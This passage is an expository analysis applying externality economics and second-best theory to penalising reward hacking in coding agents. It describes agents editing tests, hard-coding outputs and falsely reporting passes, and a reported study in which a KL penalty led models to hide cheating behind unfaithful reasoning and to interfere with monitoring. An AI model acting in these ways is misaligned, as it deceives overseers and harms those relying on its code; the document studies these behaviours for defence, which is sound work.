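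Diamond's formula needs adjusting when one person's behavior depends on what others do. A toll that reduces traffic also makes the road more attractive to drivers who hate traffic. If those drivers pollute heavily and care little about the price, the best toll is lower than the weighted average in Diamond's formula. Struyven's course notes, *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (2012), work through an extreme example of Diamond's with two drivers, one who responds to the price and one who responds mainly to congestion. If the price rises by 10%, the first driver's use of the road falls from 0.25 to about 0.21 and the second's rises from 0.075 to about 0.087. Although each driver harms the other, the best surcharge in this example is zero.

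### How a regression measures the loss

Many stand-ins vary in degree, and the penalty can vary with them. A fuel-economy rule, for example, is stricter on cars that use more fuel per mile. Jacobsen and colleagues show that the best penalty of this kind often comes from an ordinary regression, which finds the line that best predicts each product's harm from the measured feature. Each product's penalty is the harm the line predicts.

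A regression also gives a number called R², the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. It runs from 0, when the feature doesn't help predict harm, to 1, when the feature predicts harm perfectly. A regulator who charges each product for its own harm would achieve some gain over a flat charge equal to the average harm. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of that gain that a penalty on the stand-in captures.

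Suppose the developer improves the detector so that it can tell whether an edit alters an existing test or only adds new ones. Half the edits fall into each group. Rigging edits make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the best penalties are 8 and 2. A flat charge of 5 misses the true harm of every edit by 5, and the average squared error is 25. With the improved detector, the average squared error is

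0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16

and R² is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. The developer gets 36% of the gain from telling the edits apart, even though the detector sorts 80% of them correctly. If it sorted 95% correctly, R² would be 0.81. Accuracy therefore makes a stand-in look better than it is, because large mistakes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to four real cases. Fuel-economy rules performed poorly because they don't account for how long cars last. Some models cover far more miles than others before owners scrap them, so two cars with the same rating can produce very different lifetime emissions. In data on cars from model years 1988 to 1992, R² was 0.29, and overall the rules captured only a quarter to a third of the gain available from also counting lifetime mileage. Electricity prices that vary by time of day but don't track hourly costs also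 captured only a modest part of the gain. By contrast, ignoring where people use their refrigerators did little harm, although the carbon emissions from generating power differ by region. A rule based on an old fuel-economy test with random errors still captured more than 95% of the gain.

These figures depend on fairly strict conditions. The harm from each product must stay the same when the penalty changes, and people must respond linearly to penalties. The penalty's errors must also be unrelated to how strongly people respond and how easily they switch between products. This last condition is doubtful for the coding agent, because test editing and hard-coding are close substitutes, and a penalty on test changes is roughly right for test editing but far too low for hard-coding. R² would then overstate the gain, since an agent deterred from editing tests might do something worse instead.

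### Heavier cars in Japan

Jacobsen and colleagues' calculation also treats the measured feature as fixed. The fit describes which products have the feature today, but a penalty gives firms a reason to change that feature. Japan's fuel-economy rules show how precisely firms can do this.

Japan sets a fuel-economy target for each weight class, and the target falls in steps as cars get heavier. In the early 2000s, it was 13 kilometers per liter for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kilograms. Each manufacturer had to meet its targets on average across its sales. The classes were apparently meant to spread the burden, since a large car needs a bigger and more expensive improvement to reach any given figure. But a few extra kilograms could move a car into a class with an easier target.

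Ito and Sallee examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 and found heavy bunching, an excess of cars just on the lenient side of a threshold. To measure it, they fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of models at other weights and compared the count at each threshold with that curve. There were 3.75 times as many models as expected at 1,520 kilograms and 8.5 times as many at 2,020. When the government introduced new thresholds in 2009, the bunches moved to the new weights, which is hard to explain except by the rule.

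Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the rule was supposed to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to other people on the road. By a rough calculation, each year's new cars would cause 103 extra deaths over their lifetimes, a loss valued at about $1 billion. This assumes that the heavier models also made up 10% of sales, which Ito and Sallee could not confirm from their data.

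To qualify for a subsidy introduced in 2009, each car had to meet a weight-based target. Among ordinary cars, most of the models that gained the subsidy had become both more efficient and heavier. Among very small "kei" cars, whose target barely changed with weight, most had become more efficient and slightly lighter. This suggests that manufacturers added weight only where it made the target easier to meet, but the comparison is not conclusive, because buyers of small cars may care more about fuel.

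Removing the weight classes would not have been enough to make the rule efficient. Ito and Sallee simulated three ways to reach the same average fuel saving. Weight-based targets cost $1,843 per car, and nearly 30% of that came from the distortion of weight. A single target for every car cost $3,590, because some cars needed very large changes and others needed none. A single target with trading, in which manufacturers that beat the target sell credits to those that miss it, cost $731. The final version of the study, published in 2018, found a smaller difference. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that it put the weight-based rule at twice the cost of a single target with trading.

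A developer creates a similar incentive by making a penalty depend on something the agent controls. For example, a developer might allow one test edit without penalty for every 200 lines of new code, since large programs often need more changes to their tests. The agent could then gain another such edit by padding its program. Applying the same penalty to every harmful edit avoids this. It also has the same advantage as trading, because the agent can still make an unusually valuable edit and accept the penalty.

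### Cleaner cars in the laboratory

Japanese manufacturers at least changed the cars. In Europe, much of the apparent improvement in fuel economy existed only in the test results.

In 2007, the European Union announced that average emissions from new cars would have to fall to 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. The official laboratory test left manufacturers plenty of room to improve results without improving the car, according to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers used over 12 years. For cars made before 2007, the gap was small and fairly stable. It then rose quickly, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models. With a gap of 50%, a car rated at 4 liters per 100 kilometers would use 6 on the road.

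Reynaert and Sallee conclude that around 65% of the measured improvement since the rules began was false. If that share applies across Europe and each ton of carbon dioxide is valued at $40, the missing reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

Before 2007, a regression of road emissions on test results would have suggested that the test results were an excellent stand-in for road emissions. Jacobsen and colleagues found that random test errors reduce the gain by less than 5%, but manufacturers introduced errors deliberately once good results became valuable. A good fit in data collected before a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty will work.

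Reynaert and Sallee modeled how gaming emissions ratings affects car buyers, with and without an emissions rule. Without a rule, buyers who believe a false rating choose the wrong car and pay more for its apparent efficiency. With a strict rule, honest compliance is expensive, and buyers have to accept cars they like less or pay more for the ones they want. Gaming lets the manufacturer avoid some of these costs, and part of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. In the simulations, this benefit was often about ten times as large as the loss from choosing the wrong car, so buyers gained on balance even when they fully believed the false ratings. Reynaert and Sallee's 2021 journal article reports the same result over a wide range of assumptions.

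The loss fell instead on people affected by the extra emissions, who had no part in the sale. The rule also roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming the test while its competitors stayed honest. The evidence that gaming happened is stronger than the evidence about who benefited, because the gap between test and road performance comes directly from fuel records, while these simulations depend on a model of demand.

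If buyers gain from gaming, regulators cannot count on their complaints to expose it. Reynaert proposes more realistic tests, with random variation, run by third parties. The same problem could arise with an AI agent that learns to avoid the detector while still finishing tasks quickly. Its users might be satisfied, while the harm fell on whoever later depended on the code.

### Side-effect penalties

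AI researchers have also tried to find one stand-in for many harms. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room cannot list everything it should not break on the way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its path, and suggested penalizing an agent for its overall impact on its surroundings. To calculate this penalty, a designer needs a measure of change and a baseline to compare the present situation with.

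Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed one such measure in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It is based on which situations the agent could still bring about:

penalty = average over all situations of (ease of reaching it from the baseline − ease of reaching it now), counting only losses

The agent receives a small penalty for moving a vase, since it can move the vase back, and a much larger one for breaking it, because the agent can then no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact.

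The baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting situation, an obvious choice, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that people want. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi away.

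Another choice of baseline is the situation that would exist if the agent had never acted, but this can lead the agent to undo its own useful work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

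*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) avoids offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The method also measures impact differently, by giving the agent a set of extra goals and checking how each action affects its ability to achieve them:

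penalty for an action = average over the extra goals of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring abilities it does not need. The extra goals can be random. In small grid-based games, random goals were enough to prevent several kinds of side effect that the designers had not described to the agent.

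Later work extended these methods and found more problems with them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the approach to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects with a modest loss in performance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. It also described a weakness of comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that opens a door on its way out has no reason to close it, even if the wind will then blow over a vase inside, because doing nothing at that point would also leave the door open.

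*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) studies rewards that track the designer's true goal under a model's original behavior but stop tracking it as training changes that behavior. It recommends penalizing changes in the situations a model gets into, as well as in its actions. The usual KL penalty in language model training compares only the probabilities of actions.

### Keeping a model close to its original behavior

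A KL penalty is also a stand-in, with the original model as its baseline. Developers use it to keep a model's writing readable and limit unwanted drift. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the penalty usually applies to the reasoning too. Developers often read that reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch cheating.

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a small experiment on how a KL penalty affects a model that is learning to cheat. The researchers trained models on programming problems so difficult that a model solved fewer than 2% of them honestly. The instructions described three ways to make the tests pass without solving the problem, such as exiting the program before the tests could run, and told the model not to use them. The reward depended on passing the tests and formatting the reasoning correctly. The researchers compared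 runs that differed only in whether they had the KL penalty.

The models learned to cheat both with and without the penalty, but their written reasoning differed. Without the penalty, Olmo-3-32B usually described the cheat in its reasoning and then carried it out. With the penalty, its reasoning more often read like an attempt to solve the problem, but it then submitted a cheat. UK AISI calls such reasoning "unfaithful", meaning it does not match the output. About 70% of Qwen-2.5-32B's reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

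For example, suppose a successful cheat earns 4 points. The KL penalty deducts 0.5 for reasoning openly about the cheat, because the original model would rarely have written that, but only 0.1 for reasoning that resembles an honest attempt. If the model can cheat equally well after either, it scores 3.5 with open reasoning and 3.9 with misleading reasoning, so training favors the misleading kind. Training has this effect only if the model can cheat without first reasoning about it. When UK AISI asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini to find known exploits in other test environments without written reasoning, the models almost always succeeded.

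Two further runs support this account. When the penalty applied only to the code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. When the researchers subtracted half a point for unfaithful reasoning, compared with the 4 points for a successful cheat, almost all the reasoning became faithful, so a reader could see that the model was still cheating.

Making the cheating visible may make other misconduct more common. In tests of other misconduct, which included interfering with a monitoring system, models that reasoned openly about cheating misbehaved about three times as often as models that did not. UK AISI suggests that a model may absorb bad behavior more deeply when it reasons about it. But part of the difference could be measurement error. In an earlier post, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the same researchers, Golechha, Black and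 Bloom, warn that misconduct may be harder to detect in a model whose reasoning does not reveal its aims.

The evidence comes from a narrow setting. The main comparison used three repetitions with Olmo and one with Qwen, and the same three cheats worked on every problem, so a model could memorize them. The researchers do not know whether leading AI companies apply KL penalties to reasoning. Still, the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss, so even a weak stand-in can have unintended effects.

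### Questions to ask of a proposed stand-in

Suppose the coding agent's developer proposes deducting points for every changed line in the test file. The following questions help decide whether this is a good idea.

- Can the developer measure the harm itself, at least on a sample of runs? If hidden tests are affordable for one run in ten, penalizing failures on those runs may work better than penalizing changed lines on all of them.
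- Which acts will the penalty stop? If the agent gives up useful tests more readily than rigged ones, the penalty should be small, or the developer should look for another stand-in.
- What is the cheapest way for the agent to avoid the deduction? Here it could rig the tests by changing a single line, or leave the file alone and hard-code the outputs. Neither reduces the harm.
- Does the penalty depend on anything else the agent controls, such as the length of its program or the way it describes the task?
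- What is the baseline, and what would the agent gain by returning to it? If the developer counts changed lines only at the end of a run, the agent can restore the original file after using a rigged one to pass. It can also save points by deleting good tests it has just added.
- Which bad outputs would score well? A deduction for length can lower the quality of answers, and a model that refuses every request will avoid most penalties on content.
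- Will the stand-in still track the harm after training? The developer can find out by checking the harm directly in a sample of later runs, as the Dutch fuel records did for cars. If deductions fall while the harm stays the same, the agent has learned to avoid the penalty without behaving better.

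## Adjusting the penalty when some harmful acts go unpenalized

A penalty equal to the harm is the right size only if every harmful substitute has its own penalty, which a developer can't always arrange. A program can find a changed test file by comparing it with the original. Hard-coded outputs are more difficult to find because they are part of the agent's own program and can look like ordinary code. Suppose the hypothetical developer can penalize test editing, which does 10 units of harm, but not hard-coding, which does 20. The best penalty on test editing is then usually below 10, by an amount that depends on how many of the deterred edits turn into hard-coding.

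### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about situations like this. An ideal economy must meet many conditions at once, such as each price equaling the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy, even where it is still possible. Economists call the best remaining policy the second best.

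Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarizes an example from the original article. A small country makes one good and imports two others. Call the home-made good bread and the imports cheese and wine. The country has a tariff on cheese that nobody can remove, so people buy too little cheese and too much bread. Without the cheese tariff, the ideal tariff on wine would be zero. With it, the best wine tariff depends on what people consume together:

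- If wine is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on it is above zero but lower than the one on cheese. It moves some buyers back to cheese, though it also moves some to bread.
- If people have wine with cheese, the country should subsidize wine, because cheaper wine leads them to buy more cheese.
- If people have wine with bread, the wine tariff should be higher than the cheese tariff, because it also reduces the excessive demand for bread.

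Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that nobody can assume that fixing one problem while another remains will make things better, but it doesn't show that doing so always makes things worse. Other economists pointed out in the 1960s that the theorem doesn't apply where the two problems don't interact. Lipsey agrees, but knows of few real markets where anyone has shown this to be the case.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the mathematics of the second-best theorem does not depend on its economic interpretation, and that the theorem's implications in any one field are more specific than people usually suppose. For a penalty on a single act, those implications can be written as a formula.

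### The best penalty on one act

Suppose the developer raises the penalty on test editing slightly, which prevents one more edit and spares others 10 units of harm. But the agent now does something else in that run. In some fraction of such runs, called the diversion share, it hard-codes the outputs instead.

Stopping the edit also has a cost. At a penalty of t, training has already balanced two things. Moving a little more probability away from test editing would save t points of penalty per edit, but it would lose the same amount in task reward and extra KL cost. The edit that stops is therefore worth about t, and

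net gain from deterring one more edit = harm of the edit − (diversion share × harm of the substitute) − t

If there are several unpenalized substitutes, the middle term is a sum over all of them. The penalty is at its best when the gain reaches zero:

best penalty = harm of the act − sum of (diversion share × harm) over the unpenalized substitutes

This calculation counts KL divergence from the starting model as a real downside, because a model that moves far from its starting point may write worse text or lose other abilities. A developer who regards the KL penalty as only a training device would keep raising the penalty on edits for as long as each deterred edit reduced total harm, even if the model changed a great deal.

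KL-regularized training also determines the diversion share. As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability × exp(reward / β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control theory in the 2000s, which researchers training language models later largely rediscovered. Dividing the formula for one act, A, by the formula for another, B, gives

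share of A / share of B = (original share of A / original share of B) × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

A penalty on test editing does not appear in this ratio when A and B are both other acts. Honest work, hard-coding and giving up therefore stay in their current proportions of 30 to 15 to 5, and the deterred edits spread over them in those proportions. Of every 100 deterred edits, 60 become honest work, 30 become hard-coding and 10 become giving up. The diversion share for hard-coding is 30%, so

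best penalty = 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4

The table shows the effect of different penalties when β is 5. A different β would change most of the figures, but the best penalty would still be 4.

| Penalty on test editing | Edits the tests | Hard-codes | Works honestly | Gives up | Expected harm | Loss of reward and KL cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 30% | 5% | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
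| 4 | 31% | 21% | 41% | 7% | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 12% | 26% | 53% | 9% | 6.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| High enough to stop all edits | 0% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

A penalty of 10, which Pigou's rule would recommend, leaves the developer slightly worse off than no penalty. Stopping every edit doubles the rate of hard-coding and reduces expected harm only from 8 to 6. If hard-coding did more than about 33 units of harm, each deterred edit would add more harm through hard-coding (0.3 × 33 is about 10) than it removed, so any penalty on test editing would increase total harm.

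The figures include the agent's whole reward as a benefit, even the point it earns for a rigged pass. If that point is worth nothing to the user, the developer should add 1 to the harm of each kind of cheating. The best penalty then becomes 11 − 0.3 × 21, or 4.7.

If the developer finds a way to penalize hard-coding, the penalty on test editing should rise, because the correction counts only the harm from hard-coding that exceeds its own expected penalty. Suppose a detector catches half of all hard-coding and the developer deducts 20 each time. The expected penalty on hard-coding is then 10, and the best penalty on test editing is 10 − 0.3 × (20 − 10), or 7. If the expected penalty on hard-coding reaches 20, the correction is zero and Pigou's rule applies again.

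Environmental economists have studied the same problem with fuels. Fossil fuels release greenhouse gases, and growing crops for biofuel releases nitrogen, so a tax on one can increase the pollution from the other. Ren, Fullerton and Braden (2010), in *Optimal Taxation of Externalities Interacting through Markets*, found that the best tax on one of two linked harms can be above or below the ideal rate, depending largely on how easily people can switch between the two products.

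### When deterred acts do not spread in proportion

The proportional rule can be badly wrong when two acts are close substitutes. If a city banned its blue buses and left identical red ones running, nearly all the blue-bus passengers would switch to red buses, even if many other commuters drove. The proportional rule, which is based on current shares, would predict that many of those passengers would start driving.

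For a coding agent, one cause of this error is that the KL formula applies to each task separately, while a developer usually sees averages over many tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are too hard for the agent.

| | Easy tasks | Difficult tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Edits the tests | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Hard-codes the outputs | 5% | 25% | 15% |
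| Gives up | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard-codes once all editing stops | 7% | 83% | 45% |

The overall mixture is the same as before, and within each kind of task the deterred edits still spread proportionally across the alternatives. But most edits happen on difficult tasks, where the only alternatives are hard-coding and giving up. Stopping all edits would now increase expected harm from 8 to about 9. With β at 5, the best single penalty falls from 4 to about 0.6. A developer who could tell the two kinds of task apart would do better with a penalty of 8.6 on the easy ones and none on the difficult ones, where any penalty does more harm than good.

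The KL formula also assumes that training can change the probability of each response independently. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, and it makes this assumption explicit by describing the optimization as free. In a real model, every response depends on the same weights, so an update that makes test editing less likely also affects similar behavior. After the update, the agent might still be inclined to cheat but avoid the test file, in which case hard-coding would replace more than 30% of the deterred edits.

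Training might instead weaken the agent's general tendency to cheat, so that hard-coding becomes rarer too. The two acts would then be complements, like wine and cheese in Lipsey's example. The diversion share would be negative, so the correction would raise the penalty instead of lowering it. If every ten deterred edits also prevented one hard-coding, the best penalty would be 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 12.

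Acts can also be complements because they happen in the same run. If 40% of test edits come with a false report that the original tests passed, and each report does 5 units of harm, deterring an edit prevents another 2 units of harm on average, so the best penalty is 2 units higher.

A developer therefore needs to measure what the AI does instead of the acts a penalty deters. The developer can do this with the two short training runs suggested earlier for estimating which edits respond to a penalty, by checking a sample of task attempts from each for hard-coding. The developer should compare the samples separately for tasks of different difficulty.

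### Rewarding the honest alternative

The developer could leave test editing unpenalized and add a bonus for honest work, and the same reasoning gives the best size for that bonus. Each additional honest run replaces one of the other runs, which make up 70% of the total and cause all the harm. Harm averages 8 units across all runs, so each replacement prevents 8 / 0.7, or about 11.4, units on average, and the best bonus is the same amount.

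With β at 5 and no penalties, that bonus would raise honest work from 30% to 81% of runs and reduce expected harm from 8 to 2.2. The net gain, again after subtracting the KL term, is about 3.0, compared with 0.4 from the best penalty on test editing. The bonus helps more because it reduces both kinds of cheating.

The difficulty with a bonus for honest work is recognizing that work. Hidden tests can identify it for many programming tasks, but the bonus would also go to any wrong program that passes them. A bonus also can't help on tasks that the agent never solves honestly.

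A bonus and a penalty can also work together. *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) discusses research on pollution that governments cannot tax directly, such as illegal dumping. A tax on something the government can observe, combined with a subsidy for the clean alternative, can have the same effect as a tax on the pollution itself. With a bottle deposit, for example, the shop charges every customer and refunds those who return the bottle, so nobody has to catch the people who throw bottles away.

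The coding agent's developer could deduct 20 points from every run that passes the visible tests and return them if the program also passes the hidden tests. If the detector finds a test edit, the developer would return 10 points. Honest runs would then lose nothing, runs that edit tests would lose 10 points, and runs that hard-code answers would lose 20. Pigou's rule would set the same penalties, but this scheme doesn't need a detector for hard-coding. It does need good hidden tests, because an honest program that failed a faulty one would lose 20 points.

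### Penalizing a related act

Another option is to penalize something that goes along with the harm. In *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, Green and Sheshinski (1976) found that taxes or subsidies on related goods can help when harms differ from person to person and a government can't charge each person a different rate. In one of their examples, the best policy uses only these indirect measures, even though the government could also tax the harmful good. They also list cases in which only the direct tax is needed, as the usual advice says.

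The coding agent usually has to look up the expected outputs before it can hard-code them. If its developer can record when it opens the file containing them, a penalty on opening that file might reduce hard-coding. Suppose that preventing ten openings prevents three cases of hard-coding and changes nothing else. Each prevented opening then avoids 6 units of harm on average, so the best penalty on opening the file is 6, even though opening it is not itself harmful.

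In practice, an honest agent would also open the file to see why its program fails, so this penalty could do more harm than good, like the earlier penalty on every test edit. A gasoline tax is a similarly indirect charge on local air pollution, because some cars emit far more per gallon than others. Knittel and Sandler (2018) found that even the best such tax would remove less than a third of the economic loss that the pollution causes. They conclude that indirect taxes perform poorly when both the harm and people's response to the tax vary widely.

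### Weakening the main reward

Sometimes the main reward draws effort away from things the developer cannot measure. The standard analysis is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which describes its results as variations on the theme of second best. It considers a school that could pay teachers according to students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so paying for scores may lead teachers to neglect whatever is not on the test.

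If the measurement of basic skills were free of random error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus would have the same form as the diversion formula:

best bonus = value of the measured task − (diversion share × value of the unmeasured task)

Here the diversion share is the effort lost from the unmeasured task for each extra unit of effort on the measured one. Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth 10 and an hour on creative thinking is worth 8. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 0.5 × 8, or 6. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the diversion share is negative and the bonus should exceed 10.

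The best bonus can even be zero. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes a renovation on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worthless. If time spent on meeting the deadline comes directly out of time spent on detail, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for speed. This holds only if the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

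Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to AI rewards. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. A model under KL-regularized training has a rough equivalent of the contractor's willingness to work. With no reward, it keeps its original behavior, which may already include some courtesy or care.

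Reducing the coding agent's reward for passing tests could protect qualities such as readable code, if the agent sacrifices them to pass. It would do little to reduce cheating, because honest work, test editing and hard-coding all earn the same reward. Under the KL formula, a smaller reward leaves their proportions relative to each other unchanged and only makes the agent give up more often.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two measures that do not involve pay. An employer can forbid competing activities, which is most useful when the main work is hard to measure. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that rewards for the first do not reduce effort on the second. A developer could similarly have one agent write the program and another write the tests, and deny the first access to the test file.

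### Qualities that the evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI agents in general. They prove that an agent will put too little effort into any quality of its work that its evaluation does not cover. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, each of which improves with effort but with diminishing returns. The designer gives each quality a true weight, but the evaluation gives a reward weight to only some.

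The agent's behavior reflects a mixture of the two. If γ is the influence of the evaluation, between 0 and 1, then

effective weight of an evaluated quality = γ × reward weight + (1 − γ) × true weight

effective weight of any other quality = (1 − γ) × true weight

Wang and Huang divide each effective weight by the true weight and call the result the distortion index. Every quality the evaluation omits has an index of 1 − γ, which is lower than the index of any evaluated quality.

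The proof uses the fixed budget. The agent shifts effort until one more unit would bring the same effective value in any quality. Suppose the agent put more effort into a quality with the lowest index than the ideal division does. The agent's effective weights favor every evaluated quality more strongly than that one, so it would have to put more effort into those too. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. Qualities with the lowest index therefore never receive more effort than in the ideal division, and they normally receive less.

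For example, suppose passing tests, readability and security each have a true weight of 1, γ is 0.5, and every evaluated quality has a reward weight of 0.8. Suppose also that quality equals the square root of effort. The agent then makes the following choices.

| Qualities evaluated | Effort on passing tests | Effort on readability | Effort on security | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |
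| Passing tests | 62% | 19% | 19% | 1.66 |
| Passing tests and readability | 43% | 43% | 13% | 1.68 |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

When the developer adds a readability evaluation to the one for passing tests, effort on security falls from 19% to 13%, but total value rises. Wang and Huang's theorem compares an incomplete evaluation with the ideal, not outcomes with and without an additional penalty, so it gives no reason to think that adding one makes things worse. In this example, the first evaluation reduces total value and the next two increase it.

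The table also shows that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 can receive too much effort, although one of Wang and Huang's corollaries predicts too little. Passing tests has an index of 0.9, yet when it is the only quality evaluated, it receives 62% of the effort instead of the ideal 33%. With a fixed budget, only the size of an index relative to the others matters, so a developer can still use the indexes to rank qualities by risk. Wang and Huang suggest, for example, that if human raters often prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, the index for user satisfaction will exceed the one for accuracy, which predicts flattery.

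The assumption of a fixed budget is doubtful for many agents. Wang and Huang defend it by noting that computing power is always finite, but an agent that stops well before its limit could spend more effort on one quality without taking any from another. The table shows a perfect result with no evaluation at all because the agent in the model is assumed to spend its whole budget even if nothing rewards it for doing so. A developer could test the assumption by raising the limit on run length and checking whether the neglected qualities improve.

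The proof also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for the others. Wang and Huang accept that this may be false, since careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, but they expect such links to reduce the distortion without removing it. Improving one quality can also worsen another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models agents whose output qualities constrain one another, including one that can't avoid made-up facts without becoming less capable in other ways. A penalty on made-up facts would reduce that agent's other qualities even if its effort were unlimited.

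Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. If a fifth of all pairs interact and a developer can run three checks per tool, an agent with 5 tools has 7 things to check (5 tools and 2 interacting pairs), and the developer can cover them all. With 50 tools there are 295, and the developer can cover about half. With 500 tools, coverage falls to about 6%. This calculation treats every interaction as equally important and assumes that the fraction of interacting pairs stays the same, although an agent may never use most of its tools together.

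An evaluation of the final result could cover many interactions at once. In Wang and Huang's model, a single score that weighted every quality correctly would lead to the ideal division of effort, although they object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. The obstacle is measuring all the qualities, and using a single score does not make that harder.

### Objectives that leave something out

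Wang and Huang's agent neglects what the evaluation omits but still cares about it to some degree. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers an agent that does not care about it at all. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually requires less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these features.

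The first theorem shows that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every feature the objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. That level might be tolerable, but a second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. Large changes in any direction must eventually be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the person's well-being below any given level.

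One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the total can at first rise as high as 20, when all four equal 5. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement until they are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.

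A designer who looked only at the early results would think the objective was working. The same could happen with a penalty on test editing. At first, the model might mostly replace the deterred edits with honest work, but with further training it might replace the remaining ones with hard-coding.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every feature omitted from its objective at its current level, as the side-effect penalties described earlier try to do. If it can, any gain on the stated objective is a real gain. The second is to keep updating the objective so that it always includes the features that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and never damages one feature without improving another. Without that last assumption, the safest choice is to switch the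 robot off at once. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

The theorems concern optimization that continues without limit, but developers stop training at some point, and a KL penalty holds a model near its original behavior. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also do not compare one incomplete objective with another, so their results don't count against adding a missing penalty. The results do support recalculating the penalty as training proceeds. For example, if hard-coding grows from 15% to 25% of runs while test editing stays at 50%, hard-coding's diversion share rises from 30% to 50%, and the best penalty on test editing drops from 4 to zero.

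### Whether to correct one problem at a time

When a developer fixes one problem, another can get worse. Economists have argued since 1956 about whether this kind of risk means one should fix everything or nothing. In 1977 Yew-Kwang Ng defended using the ideal rule when nobody knows in which direction the second-best policy differs from it. Ng assumed that each further step away from the ideal rule does more damage than the last. A mistaken adjustment would then do more harm than a correct one of the same size would do good, so on average it is better not to adjust.

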